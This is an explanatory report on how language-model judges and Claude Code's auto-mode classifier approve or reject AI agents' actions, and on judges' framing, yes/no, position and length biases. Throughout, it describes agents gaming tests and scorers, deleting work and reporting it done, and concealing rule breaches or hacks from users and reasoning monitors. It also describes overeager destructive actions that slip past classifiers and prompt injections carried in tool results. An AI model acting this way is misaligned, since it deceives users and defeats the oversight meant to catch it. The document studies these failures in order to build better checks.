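# Biases of language-model judges that approve or reject what AI agents do

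## What an automated approval check decides

An automated approval check is a step in which a language model accepts or rejects something that an AI agent has done or is about to do. An agent is a program, also built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. In the past, users approved such actions themselves when prompted, and many still do. But in Claude Code, a programming agent, software now makes most of these decisions by default on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier screens each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

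That classifier screens for harm. A broader decision is whether the user would accept how the agent did the work, and a user might refuse even a harmless method.

Researchers call a model that gives such a verdict a judge. It usually reads a trajectory, which is the record of an agent's run. The trajectory lists the agent's actions, the result of each and often the agent's written reasoning. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents judging as a function, y = J(x, C), where x is what is being judged, C is any context supplied with it (such as the user's instructions or a list of criteria) and y is the verdict. Such a judge has only x, C and what it learned in training. If a command emptied a database table and the log does not show it, the judge cannot find out. The survey is mostly about a newer kind of judge that can, because it rereads files or reruns code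 before deciding.

A judge can look at one case alone and return a score or a yes or no, or it can compare two cases and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that, for chatbot answers, single scores may miss small differences and can drift when the judge model changes. Comparison handles small differences better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten runs make 45 pairs. A comparison also produces a winner even if both agents cheated, so being the better of two doesn't make a run acceptable. An approval check therefore has to judge the single case at some point, even where comparison helps to choose among several runs.

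An automated approval check can make a wrong approval, which accepts conduct that the user would refuse, or a wrong rejection, which refuses conduct that the user would accept. This report uses these terms instead of "false positive" because some papers count a flagged cheat as the positive result and others count an approval.

### Why a passed test does not settle it

Much of what agents do already comes with a test, such as whether code runs or a form has all its fields, but passing that test is not enough to justify approval.

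*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants six orders reconciled against their delivery records. The agent reconciles three, removes the other three from the task's scope, marks everything still in scope as complete, and reports that every in-scope order is complete. The visible score is the share of in-scope orders marked complete, which is three out of three, or 1.0. True progress is the share of the six required orders with a correct entry, which is 0.5. Restoring the three missing orders to the scope lowers the visible score to 0.5 as well.

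The gap between the two numbers does not by itself show that the agent's method was bad. An agent that works through all six orders, makes mistakes in three and marks them all complete also ends with a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5. Its user would want the errors fixed but would have little objection to how it did the job. Yet its report is less accurate than the one from the agent that cut the scope, because it presents three faulty entries as finished work, while the other report is literally true.

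Something very close to the six-order case has happened in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests, failed to convert one, and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary for the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick.

Agents also tamper with measurements. The evaluation group METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scoring program compared the routine's output with a known correct answer and timed it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents a run in which o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and switched off the synchronization that the timer depended on. The output was correct and the measured time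 was close to zero, so both checks passed even though o3 had not written a fast routine.

Better tests help with known tricks, but there is reason to expect the problem to persist. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a lossy copy of what the user intends. It can leave out constraints that seemed too obvious to state and alternatives that the user had already ruled out, so an agent can follow the prompt to the letter and still violate the user's intention. A test written from the prompt loses even more of that intention. The paper relies on a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which states that some change in behavior will raise a stand-in measure while lowering the true objective, unless one of the two gives every behavior the same score. The theorem shows that such behavior is possible, but not how often agents find it or look for it.

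Measured rates of misconduct vary widely with the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In Zhang's study of real coding sessions, a judge found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of those from Zhang's own organization, the research nonprofit Transluce. The studies count different things, and Zhang's figures leave out milder cases. Still, if the rate is near 2%, nearly everything the judge reads will be free of serious misconduct, so even a small tendency to reject honest work would produce more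 wrong rejections than there are cases of serious misconduct.

### The disclosure test

If neither the score nor the gap behind it is enough to decide whether to approve an action, the check needs another criterion. One candidate is whether the user would accept the agent's method if someone described it to them in full (the disclosure test).

The disclosure test is close to an existing definition of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer "would not want if they understood". The disclosure test replaces the designer with the user and turns the definition into a question that a judge can answer about a single run.

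The disclosure test's main advantage is that it does not reject an action merely for being unusual. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. A judge that rejected whatever looked odd would have rejected it. The move passes the disclosure test because people wanted AlphaGo only to win within the rules, and a full description of the move contains nothing they would object to. A full description of o3's graphics routine would include the fact that it copied the answer from the scoring program, which few users would accept. When METR asked o3 ten times whether that plan adhered to the user's intention, the model answered no every time.

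That result suggests that a language model can often apply the test, but a disclosure test that relies on the agent's own description would miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. On some other tasks, o3 reliably maintained that its hacks were what the user wanted. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

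The test also has to account for what the user has ruled out for the particular task. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed agents' attempts at CVE-Bench, a set of tasks in which the agent must exploit a particular software flaw. The instructions forbade looking up additional details about the flaw. Some agents downloaded the target program's source code, as human security researchers often would, and CAISI decided this was reasonable. It rewrote the rule to allow source code but forbid ready-made exploits and detailed analyses of the flaw. With clearer rules in the prompts, its model reviewers also raised fewer false alarms, and some of the apparent disagreement over methods turned out to have been about what the task permitted.

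Better rules would not settle some cases. METR observed agents writing code to read the answers to a programming contest from a location that did not contain them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking but was unsure whether the failed attempts were cheating. A user who knew all the details might object to the attempt or might not mind.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a related but stricter test, which checks what an action assumes. Cancelling "the reservation", for instance, assumes that there is only one. The action is licensed if each assumption meets one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. In the six-order run, removing three orders assumes that the user can do without them. Nothing in the run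 shows that, the user never agreed to it, and the final report doesn't mention it, so the removal overreaches.

The two standards can give different verdicts on the same action. The disclosure test is hypothetical, so an agent can pass it without telling the user anything, provided the user would not have minded. The licensing rule requires actual evidence, agreement or notice, in time to matter. It is easier to verify from a record, but stricter on an agent that correctly guessed the user would not mind.

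### One run, two true descriptions

"Described in full" conceals a choice, because a full description can take many forms. Here is one account of the six-order run:

> The agent narrowed the scope from six orders to three and reconciled all three.

And here is another:

> The user asked for six orders. The agent did three, removed the other three from the list, and reported the list as complete.

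Both accounts are true, and both include the facts that matter: the user wanted six orders, and the agent completed three, removed the other three, and marked everything left as complete. The wording of the first account suggests a sensible decision about priorities and encourages approval, while the second encourages refusal. The judge should refuse whichever account it reads, because the user asked for all six orders and never agreed to fewer.

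The agent's own report has a different defect. In it, the agent says that every in-scope order is complete but doesn't mention the removal. A judge with access to the log can fill in that omission, but can't tell from the log whether "narrowed" or "struck off" is the fairer verb.

### Four biases

A judge that approves the run under one account and refuses it under the other shows framing sensitivity, which means its verdict changes when the same facts are described or asked about in different words. People do this too. Position bias is a preference based on where an option appears rather than what it contains. Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter text beyond what the content justifies. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text written by itself or by another model in its family.

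Most of this list dates from early work on chatbots. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had language models grade chatbot answers and named position bias, verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) and self-enhancement bias (a model's preference for its own answers). They demonstrated the first two but could not determine from their data whether the third was real.

Judges have improved a lot since then, but the biases remain. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports all three in judges that read images as well as text, and finds that length is a bigger problem than position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may fail on another's.

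### Noise and bias

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same trajectory. Asking several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise. CAISI similarly pools scores from several independent model reviewers. It found that pooling reduces the effect of an occasional mistake by any one reviewer, and that cases where the reviewers disagreed helped identify unclear rules.

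The gain is easy to work out. Suppose each of five votes on a case is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if three, four or five votes are wrong:

- three wrong: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- four wrong: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- all five wrong: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

That adds up to about 5.8%, down from 20% for a single vote. Seven votes would bring it to 3.3%.

All of this holds only if the five votes err independently. If the judge errs because the description it reads says "narrowed the scope", all five votes are based on those same words and tend to err in the same direction, so counting them doesn't remove the error.

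Real judges presumably make errors of both kinds. A judge whose single votes are wrong 20% of the time overall, as before, could be always wrong on one case in ten and wrong at random one time in nine on the rest. A majority of five votes would then be wrong on about 11% of cases, and no number of extra votes would bring that below 10%. Voting can even make errors more common. If a bias makes each vote wrong 80% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 94% of the time, and the near-unanimous result looks more trustworthy than a single verdict.

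Such shared errors do occur. Kezendirane gave a Gemini model 25 runs containing a trick that none of the prompts named, and the model flagged none of the runs under any prompt. More votes from that judge would very probably have given the same answer.

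## Choosing what the judge sees: the agent's actions or its account of them

Polling a judge several times doesn't correct an error caused by the text it reads, so anyone who sets up an approval check has to decide what that text includes.

A trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and the result of each call. The judge could also read the user's messages, the agent's final report, or records that the agent doesn't write, such as a database log or the edit history of a shared file.

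The table shows what a judge could learn about the six-order run from five combinations of this material. In that run, the agent reconciled three orders and removed the other three from the list.

| What the judge reads | What it can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The final report | The agent reports every in-scope order as complete | The list used to be longer |
| The agent's actions | The agent deleted three entries from the list | Whether the user asked for that |
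| The actions and the user's messages | The user wanted six orders and never mentioned dropping any | Whether the agent had read something that justified the deletion |
| The full trajectory, with reasoning | What the agent read and what reason it gave | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Records kept outside the agent | The list shrank from six to three, and the missing orders still have unmatched delivery records | What the user asked for, unless the judge also reads the request |

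For this run, the actions and the user's messages are enough to justify a refusal. But suppose a tool result had shown that the customer cancelled the three orders that morning. Removing them would then be sensible, and a judge that never saw the result would wrongly refuse the run. Or suppose the agent's reasoning had called the three orders "out of scope for this pass" without evidence. A judge that read the phrase might approve the run because of it. Extra material can add a missing fact or a misleading description, and the designer has to choose what the judge sees without knowing which it will be in a given run.

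### Judging by the report or the finished work

A final report is short and takes little compute to judge, and it is often the only thing the user reads. But the agent decides what goes into it. A judge that read only the summary would have approved the agent in Zhang's study that deleted a software test and reported the tests as converted.

The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a more deliberate case, in which an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent recognized that a rule applied and that it could comply by declining. It broke the rule anyway, reasoned about concealing this, and left the breach out of its message to the user.

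Showing the judge the finished work as well helps only if the fault is visible in that work. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent found the task's public code repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Its file passed all ten tests. Another agent worked from the billing records and got the same score. A list of customer groupings doesn't show how the agent produced it, so a judge that saw only the two files would have no reason to treat them differently.

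Sampling the beginning and end of a long log is not enough either. In the 314 hacked runs that Zheng, Di and colleagues studied, agents usually did legitimate work first. The median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

### How auto mode limits what its judge reads

Claude Code's auto mode judges actions together with the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the actions they were asked to approve, and constant prompts lead people to stop paying close attention.

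Many actions never reach auto mode's classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, and also edit files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier. If the list of six orders were a file in the project folder, the agent could delete three entries without any check, whereas the classifier would see the deletion before it ran if the orders were rows in a company database.

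The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic describes) that works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow. If it answers yes, the action goes to the second stage, where the model reads the same text again and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

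In both stages, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its tool calls, and everything the tools return.

The classifier is not shown the agent's prose because an agent can talk a judge into a bad decision. The agent might write that a deletion is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a judge that reads this may accept it. The classifier is not shown tool results either, because they can carry prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. If a planted instruction persuades the agent to send the user's secret settings to an outside address, the classifier sees only that the agent is about to send secrets to an address the user never mentioned.

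Anthropic still has to tell the classifier how to read what remains. Under its prompt, the classifier must judge a command by what it would do, not by how harmless it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

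Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user would approve. When it read only the tool calls, it let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for. If the user in the six-order case had written "take the three cancelled orders off the list", a judge that couldn't see that message would see only an unexplained deletion.

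Overeager actions are close to what the disclosure test is meant to catch, so it matters that the judge did worse on them when it saw more material. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and also gives the agent's framing less room to influence the verdict. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic restored the prose and the tool results at the same time. If framing caused the worse result, a designer who wasn't worried about prompt injection could restore the tool results and leave out only the prose. If length caused it, restoring the tool results would hurt too, though a short extract might not. Anthropic gives no figures for either alternative, so the size of the effect is also unknown.

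### What still gets through

Anthropic gives error rates for the version of the classifier it chose, which it tested on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

| | Wrong rejections, real tool calls | Wrong approvals, overeager actions | Wrong approvals, generated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
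| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrong rejections, but it also reverses some correct ones, raising wrong approvals of overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try another approach, so a wrong rejection usually leads to one retry, while a wrong approval could destroy the user's database. Anthropic presents the system as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, and says that it is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

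The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to judge.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite a shared history, but it misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's work. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every wording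 it tried did more harm than good.

So the messages that keep the judge from blocking legitimate requests can also lead it to see permission where none was given. In the six-order case, it might mistake an earlier remark such as "keep the list tidy" for permission.

### Approval from a user who didn't know

Judges that read whole conversations make a similar mistake with what users say afterward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding sessions checked by software engineers. Of these, 249 are honest and the rest contain reward hacking. For each model they tested, the researchers read 34 randomly chosen sessions to examine the reasoning behind its right and wrong verdicts.

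In some sessions, the user didn't notice the hack and accepted the work. The judges often cited this acceptance as a reason to pass the run, with remarks such as "the user explicitly accepted this". Under the disclosure test, the acceptance shouldn't count, because the user had not been told about the hack.

Similarly, when an agent was open about a shortcoming, such as inefficient code or excessive tool use, judges tended to take its self-awareness as a sign that the run was honest. An admission deserves some credit because it gives the user a chance to object, but it doesn't show that the user would agree, so a judge still has to consider whether they would.

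Deshpande and colleagues identified these patterns by reading the judges' explanations. They didn't remove the user's acceptance from a session and check whether the verdict changed, so the explanations may not give the real cause of the mistakes. The sessions are also synthetic, and their users may be more trusting than real ones. Still, Anthropic's misses, which involve real users and a different judge, also come from treating a sign of approval as broader than it was.

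A designer can reduce the problem by separating the messages the user wrote before the action from those they wrote after it. Only the earlier messages can authorize the action, because the later ones respond to whatever the agent had told the user by then. If the user answers the six-order report with "great, thanks", the reply shows that they liked the report, but it is no evidence of whether they would accept the removal of three orders, which the report never mentioned.

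The agent's instructions to other agents also need to be checked. An agent can pass part of its work to a helper, and in the helper's transcript the first agent's instruction appears where a user's message would normally be. If the first agent tells a helper to delete three orders, the deletion looks authorized in the helper's transcript, even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction when the first agent issues it, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. When the helper finishes, the classifier also reviews its full history of actions.

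The judges in TRACE did better when they focused on the agent's work itself. When they reached correct verdicts, they tended to quote the suspicious code and explain its effect, for example that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values. They also compared what the agent had done with a legitimate way of doing the same thing.

### What the reasoning reveals

Hiding the agent's prose from the judge prevents the prose from persuading it, but also hides any admission of misconduct. In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, one language model monitored another for reward hacking on programming tasks. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The paper found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

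The two studies looked for different kinds of misconduct, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's. An agent that sets out to cheat may say so in its reasoning, whereas an overeager agent thinks it is helping, and Anthropic notes that its reasoning contains nothing hostile. The overeager agent's action looks like ordinary problem-solving that went too far, and its explanation may be persuasive because it isn't deceptive.

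In the six-order run, the agent's reasoning could either help or mislead the judge. If the agent wrote "these three are hard to match, so I'll drop them and the score will still be full", that would be enough to decide the case. If it mistakenly believed the three orders were duplicates, its reasoning would be much more reassuring, and a judge that trusted it would probably approve.

Researchers found that judges' verdicts on web tasks shift when the agent's written reasoning changes but its actions stay the same.

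Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that models sometimes justified an answer after the fact, at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on. All of these models are now old. The low rates for the better reasoners are encouraging, but those models had no particular reason to hide anything.

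Training can give a model such a reason. *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding agents according to a monitor's verdict on their reasoning could make them more capable and better aligned, as long as the training pressure wasn't too strong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run with more sustained pressure, separate from any released model, in which the penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

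In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often. If hacking increased by about as much as the features associated with it, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

A judge that relied on confessions would have missed about one hack in nine at the start of that run and more than one in three at the end. It would also have reported a large improvement, because confessions became rarer.

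A developer can also expose a model's reasoning to the training process by accident. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. People who build an approval check around another company's agent may have no way of knowing whether its reasoning was exposed in this way.

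Still, the agent's reasoning is useful if the judge treats an admission of cheating as a good reason to refuse, and an innocent explanation or silence as only a weak reason to approve. One way to do this is to use two judges. The main judge reads the actions and the user's messages. The second reads the reasoning and can raise an objection, but can't overrule the main judge's refusal. Anthropic similarly describes its classifier and reasoning monitors as complementary, because the classifier can block a harmful action even if the agent hid its intentions, and a monitor can detect bad intentions behind an action that looks harmless.

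### Records the agent didn't write

Neither judge in that arrangement can tell whether the agent's facts are right, because neither sees tool results. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that wants to cancel a job called "abc123", which the user never mentioned by name. The agent may have found the name by querying the system or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding tool results helps protect the judges from planted instructions.

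Removing everything the agent saw does more harm to a check that applies the licensing rule from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, because that rule depends partly on what the agent has seen, which the judge then can't confirm. In the version of the six-order run with the three cancelled orders, the cancellation notice would be in a tool result, so a judge working under auto mode's restrictions wouldn't see it and would wrongly refuse the deletion.

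Zheng, Di and colleagues make a stronger case for giving the judge additional evidence. They gave a language model the task, the agent's trajectory and the final score, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. On a sample of 40 hacked and honest trajectories, the model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three tries, it wrongly approved 65% of the hacked trajectories and wrongly rejected 62.5% of the honest ones.

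The model scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that a trajectory doesn't carry enough information for reliable detection, but missing information alone should only reduce the model to guessing. With a sample this small, some of the shortfall could be luck. Otherwise, something in the trajectories or in the question must have pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

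Their own system, BenchShield, also uses evidence from the software that runs the test. It records which protected files became visible to the agent, what the agent changed, which files went to the scoring program and where the final score came from. The researchers tried it on 144 cases. It gave no verdict in 18 of them because evidence was lacking or conflicting, and it was right in 121 of the other 126, or 96%. It wrongly labelled three honest runs as hacking and two hacked runs as harmless.

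The extra records account for only part of the rise from 36% to 96%. BenchShield ran on different cases, and 34 of them were the tasks' own reference solutions, which it passed easily. It could also abstain, which the other model couldn't. And it divides the work among several language models, each reading only the evidence for one narrow question.

That division may explain part of the improvement, because some of the decisive evidence was already in the agent's actions. In one run, an agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent, try it on the output of a small language model, and report the results. Its program memorized the examples it had been given and searched the scoring program's memory for the expected verdict. It filled the results file from the answer key. The log contained only permitted actions, since the task required the agent to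 write those files. BenchShield detected the cheating because one of its models read the files, the edits that produced them, and a statement of the task's purpose. That model didn't see the rest of the transcript or the score.

In another run, an agent had to make a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The agent's program contained a function that rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which makes nearly any movement physically possible. Again, the only suspicious thing in the log was the text of the file. A judge of actions therefore needs to see what the agent wrote, because a record showing only that the agent edited solve.py would be useless here.

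The robot program also shows that an agent's actions and explanations are hard to separate completely. The agent had left a note in its code that the function produced a "checker-friendly near-massless model". Removing the agent's messages from a transcript wouldn't remove that note. This one was a confession, but a note such as "temporary file, safe to delete" would also reach the judge and might persuade it.

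A transcript shows what an agent tried, but often only outside records show whether the attempt affected the score. Many of the agents that Zheng, Di and colleagues studied tried to exploit a weakness that turned out not to exist, and the people labeling these attempts could determine what had happened only because the scoring program's records had survived. Whether an attempt worked matters less for an approval check than for a benchmark, because a user may object to an attempt to steal the answers even if it failed.

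The full BenchShield analysis costs between $5 and $10 per case, mostly for the language models that interpret the evidence. That is far too much to spend on every command an agent runs, but it might be reasonable for one important result. The part that only compares recorded events with fixed rules uses no language model and finishes in under two minutes. An even simpler program could check the six-order run by comparing the user's original list with the final one and looking up each missing order in the company's records. The judge would then read the user's request, the agent's actions and a one-line note that three orders are missing and none of them was cancelled.

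## Wording the question and handling notes from earlier reviewers

A judge can change its verdict when someone rewords the question, even if it has the right evidence. For example, an approval check could use the question "Would the user approve of how the agent did this?", "Would the user object?" or "Did the agent break a rule?"

These questions don't mean quite the same thing. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and also tidies the spacing in the file. Many users would neither approve nor object, because they wouldn't care. An accurate judge would answer no to the first two questions, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether indifference counts as acceptance. It does under the disclosure test, which requires only that the user would accept the method.

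A judge asked whether an agent broke a rule can miss bad conduct that nobody thought to forbid. In the six-order run, no instruction told the agent to leave the list alone, so a judge could truthfully answer that the agent broke no rule. Judges asked this question may also flag conduct that nobody minds. The agents that downloaded source code in CAISI's review arguably broke the letter of their instructions, but CAISI considered the download reasonable.

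For the six-order run, the right answers are no to "would the user approve?" and yes to "would the user object?" A judge that tends to answer no would refuse the run under the first wording and accept it under the second.

### Habits of saying yes or no

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured this bias in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, across 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Huang used 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and harming one person to save others. Each model was asked whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it.

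A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?", so its rates of answering yes to the two questions should add up to 1. Huang's basic measure amounts to the sum of those rates minus 1. It is 0 for a coherent model, +1 for a model that always answers yes and −1 for one that always answers no.

With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came before "no" in the list of answers. It was rejecting almost everything, whichever way the question pointed. Huang also ran the questions with "no" listed first. The average of the two scores measures the pull of the word itself, which was −0.70, and half the difference measures the pull of its position, which was −0.21. From these figures, the score with "no" listed first works out at −0.49. Changing the order of two words therefore removed almost half of the apparent bias, and the rest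 remained. (Huang could not decode some of this model's answers, so its figures rest on fewer complete comparisons than planned.)

GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked balanced on the same test, scoring −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant agreeing with the question. Averaged over letters, orders and both versions of the question, the model leaned toward agreeing with what the question proposed, by +0.42. It still did so with other labels, such as numbers or plus and minus signs. In the yes-or-no format, a bias against the word "yes" may have canceled out this lean toward agreement.

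An approval check built on a judge like Sonnet 4.5 would tend to refuse runs when asked whether to approve them and accept them when asked whether to object. A check built on a judge that leans like Luna would tend to do the opposite. Either pattern could arise without any assessment of the agent.

These pulls matter most in borderline cases. Huang models the probability that a judge endorses an action as

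p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is how strongly the model favors the action, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated separately from numerical ratings. The strength of the pull is m, and its sign depends on the wording. The value s sets how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as θ rises, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the probability of endorsing an action the model clearly dislikes (θ = −0.8) is 0.4% under one wording and 8% under the other. For a borderline action (θ = −0.1), the probabilities are 12% and 73%. A test of only blatant cheating would therefore make this judge look robust, even though its verdicts on harder cases depended mostly on the wording.

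Moral dilemmas are designed to be harder than ordinary agent runs, most of which are routine, so Huang's figures probably overstate the effect on those runs. The figures may be more accurate for the cases where a designer most wants a judge.

### What a "not" does

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 ethical dilemmas. One version of each proposal said that the people involved should take some action, and another said that they should not. Each model answered every version 30 times.

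Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed with the positive proposal 24% of the time and disagreed with the negative one 77% of the time. Elkins and Chun count both answers as endorsing the action, so endorsement appears to jump from 24% to 77%. A simpler description is that these models disagreed with each proposal about three-quarters of the time.

Commercial models were steadier, but agreement between models still fell from 73% on the positive version to 59% on the negative one. Removing randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the problem, but reasoning did. Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to changes in framing with reasoning than without. These models are about a year old, and Huang's results on newer models suggest that reasoning changes the form of the bias more reliably than it removes it.

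Elkins and Chun also found that forcing a model to agree or disagree can misrepresent its view. A model that disagrees with "they should not do it" may think the action is merely permissible, or may not want to take a side. When people read a sample of the full responses, the agree-or-disagree answers turned out to have overcounted real endorsement by 38%. In 13% of the responses, the reasons contradicted the answer. An approval check should therefore let the judge say that it can't tell, and someone should read a sample of the explanations.

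One alternative is to let the judge state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. Huang tried this, and recorders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right. Elkins and Chun were less successful because their recording model turned hedges and abstentions into firm positions. Huang's recorders had an explicit option for "no clear commitment", which may explain the difference.

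Asking about a rule doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions such as whether a person's legal problem concerns the courts. They asked each question in many forms, including "This is not a courts question, correct?", and sometimes built in a one-sided premise. Models with strong average accuracy could still get at least one form of a question wrong. Getting every form right is a severe standard, because each yes-or-no case came in more than 54 forms. A model that got each of 54 forms right 98% of the time, independently, would get all of them right only about a third of the time. Even so, a designer can easily write a one-sided premise by accident. For example, "Given that the agent narrowed the scope, did it break a rule?" already describes the removal of three orders as a sensible choice.

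For an approval check, the most direct protection is to ask the judge separately whether the user would approve and whether the user would object, without showing it its first answer. The run passes if the judge answers yes to approval and no to objection, and fails if the answers are reversed. Two yeses show a tendency to agree, so that run should go to a person. Two noes could mean either that the judge tends to say no or that the user doesn't care, and the judge's explanation may show which. This doubles the number of questions the judge must answer, but a designer could limit it to important actions.

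### Rewording without changing the meaning

Verdicts also change between differently worded questions that are meant to be equivalent. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges a set of 880 items. Each judge answered each item under two such wordings, for example "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Because a judge may disagree with itself even when nothing changes, the researchers also repeated each instruction word for word. They then subtracted the agreement under identical wording from the agreement under different wording.

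Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, repeated its verdict on every factual statement when the instruction stayed the same, and on 95.6% of them when the instruction was reworded. Rewording reduced agreement by 4.4 percentage points. For each task, the averages below exclude judges whose own verdicts matched less than 90% of the time.

| What the judge decided | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
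| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. An approval check has to end in a yes or no, so a designer gains little by asking for a fine-grained score first, unless the score has another use.

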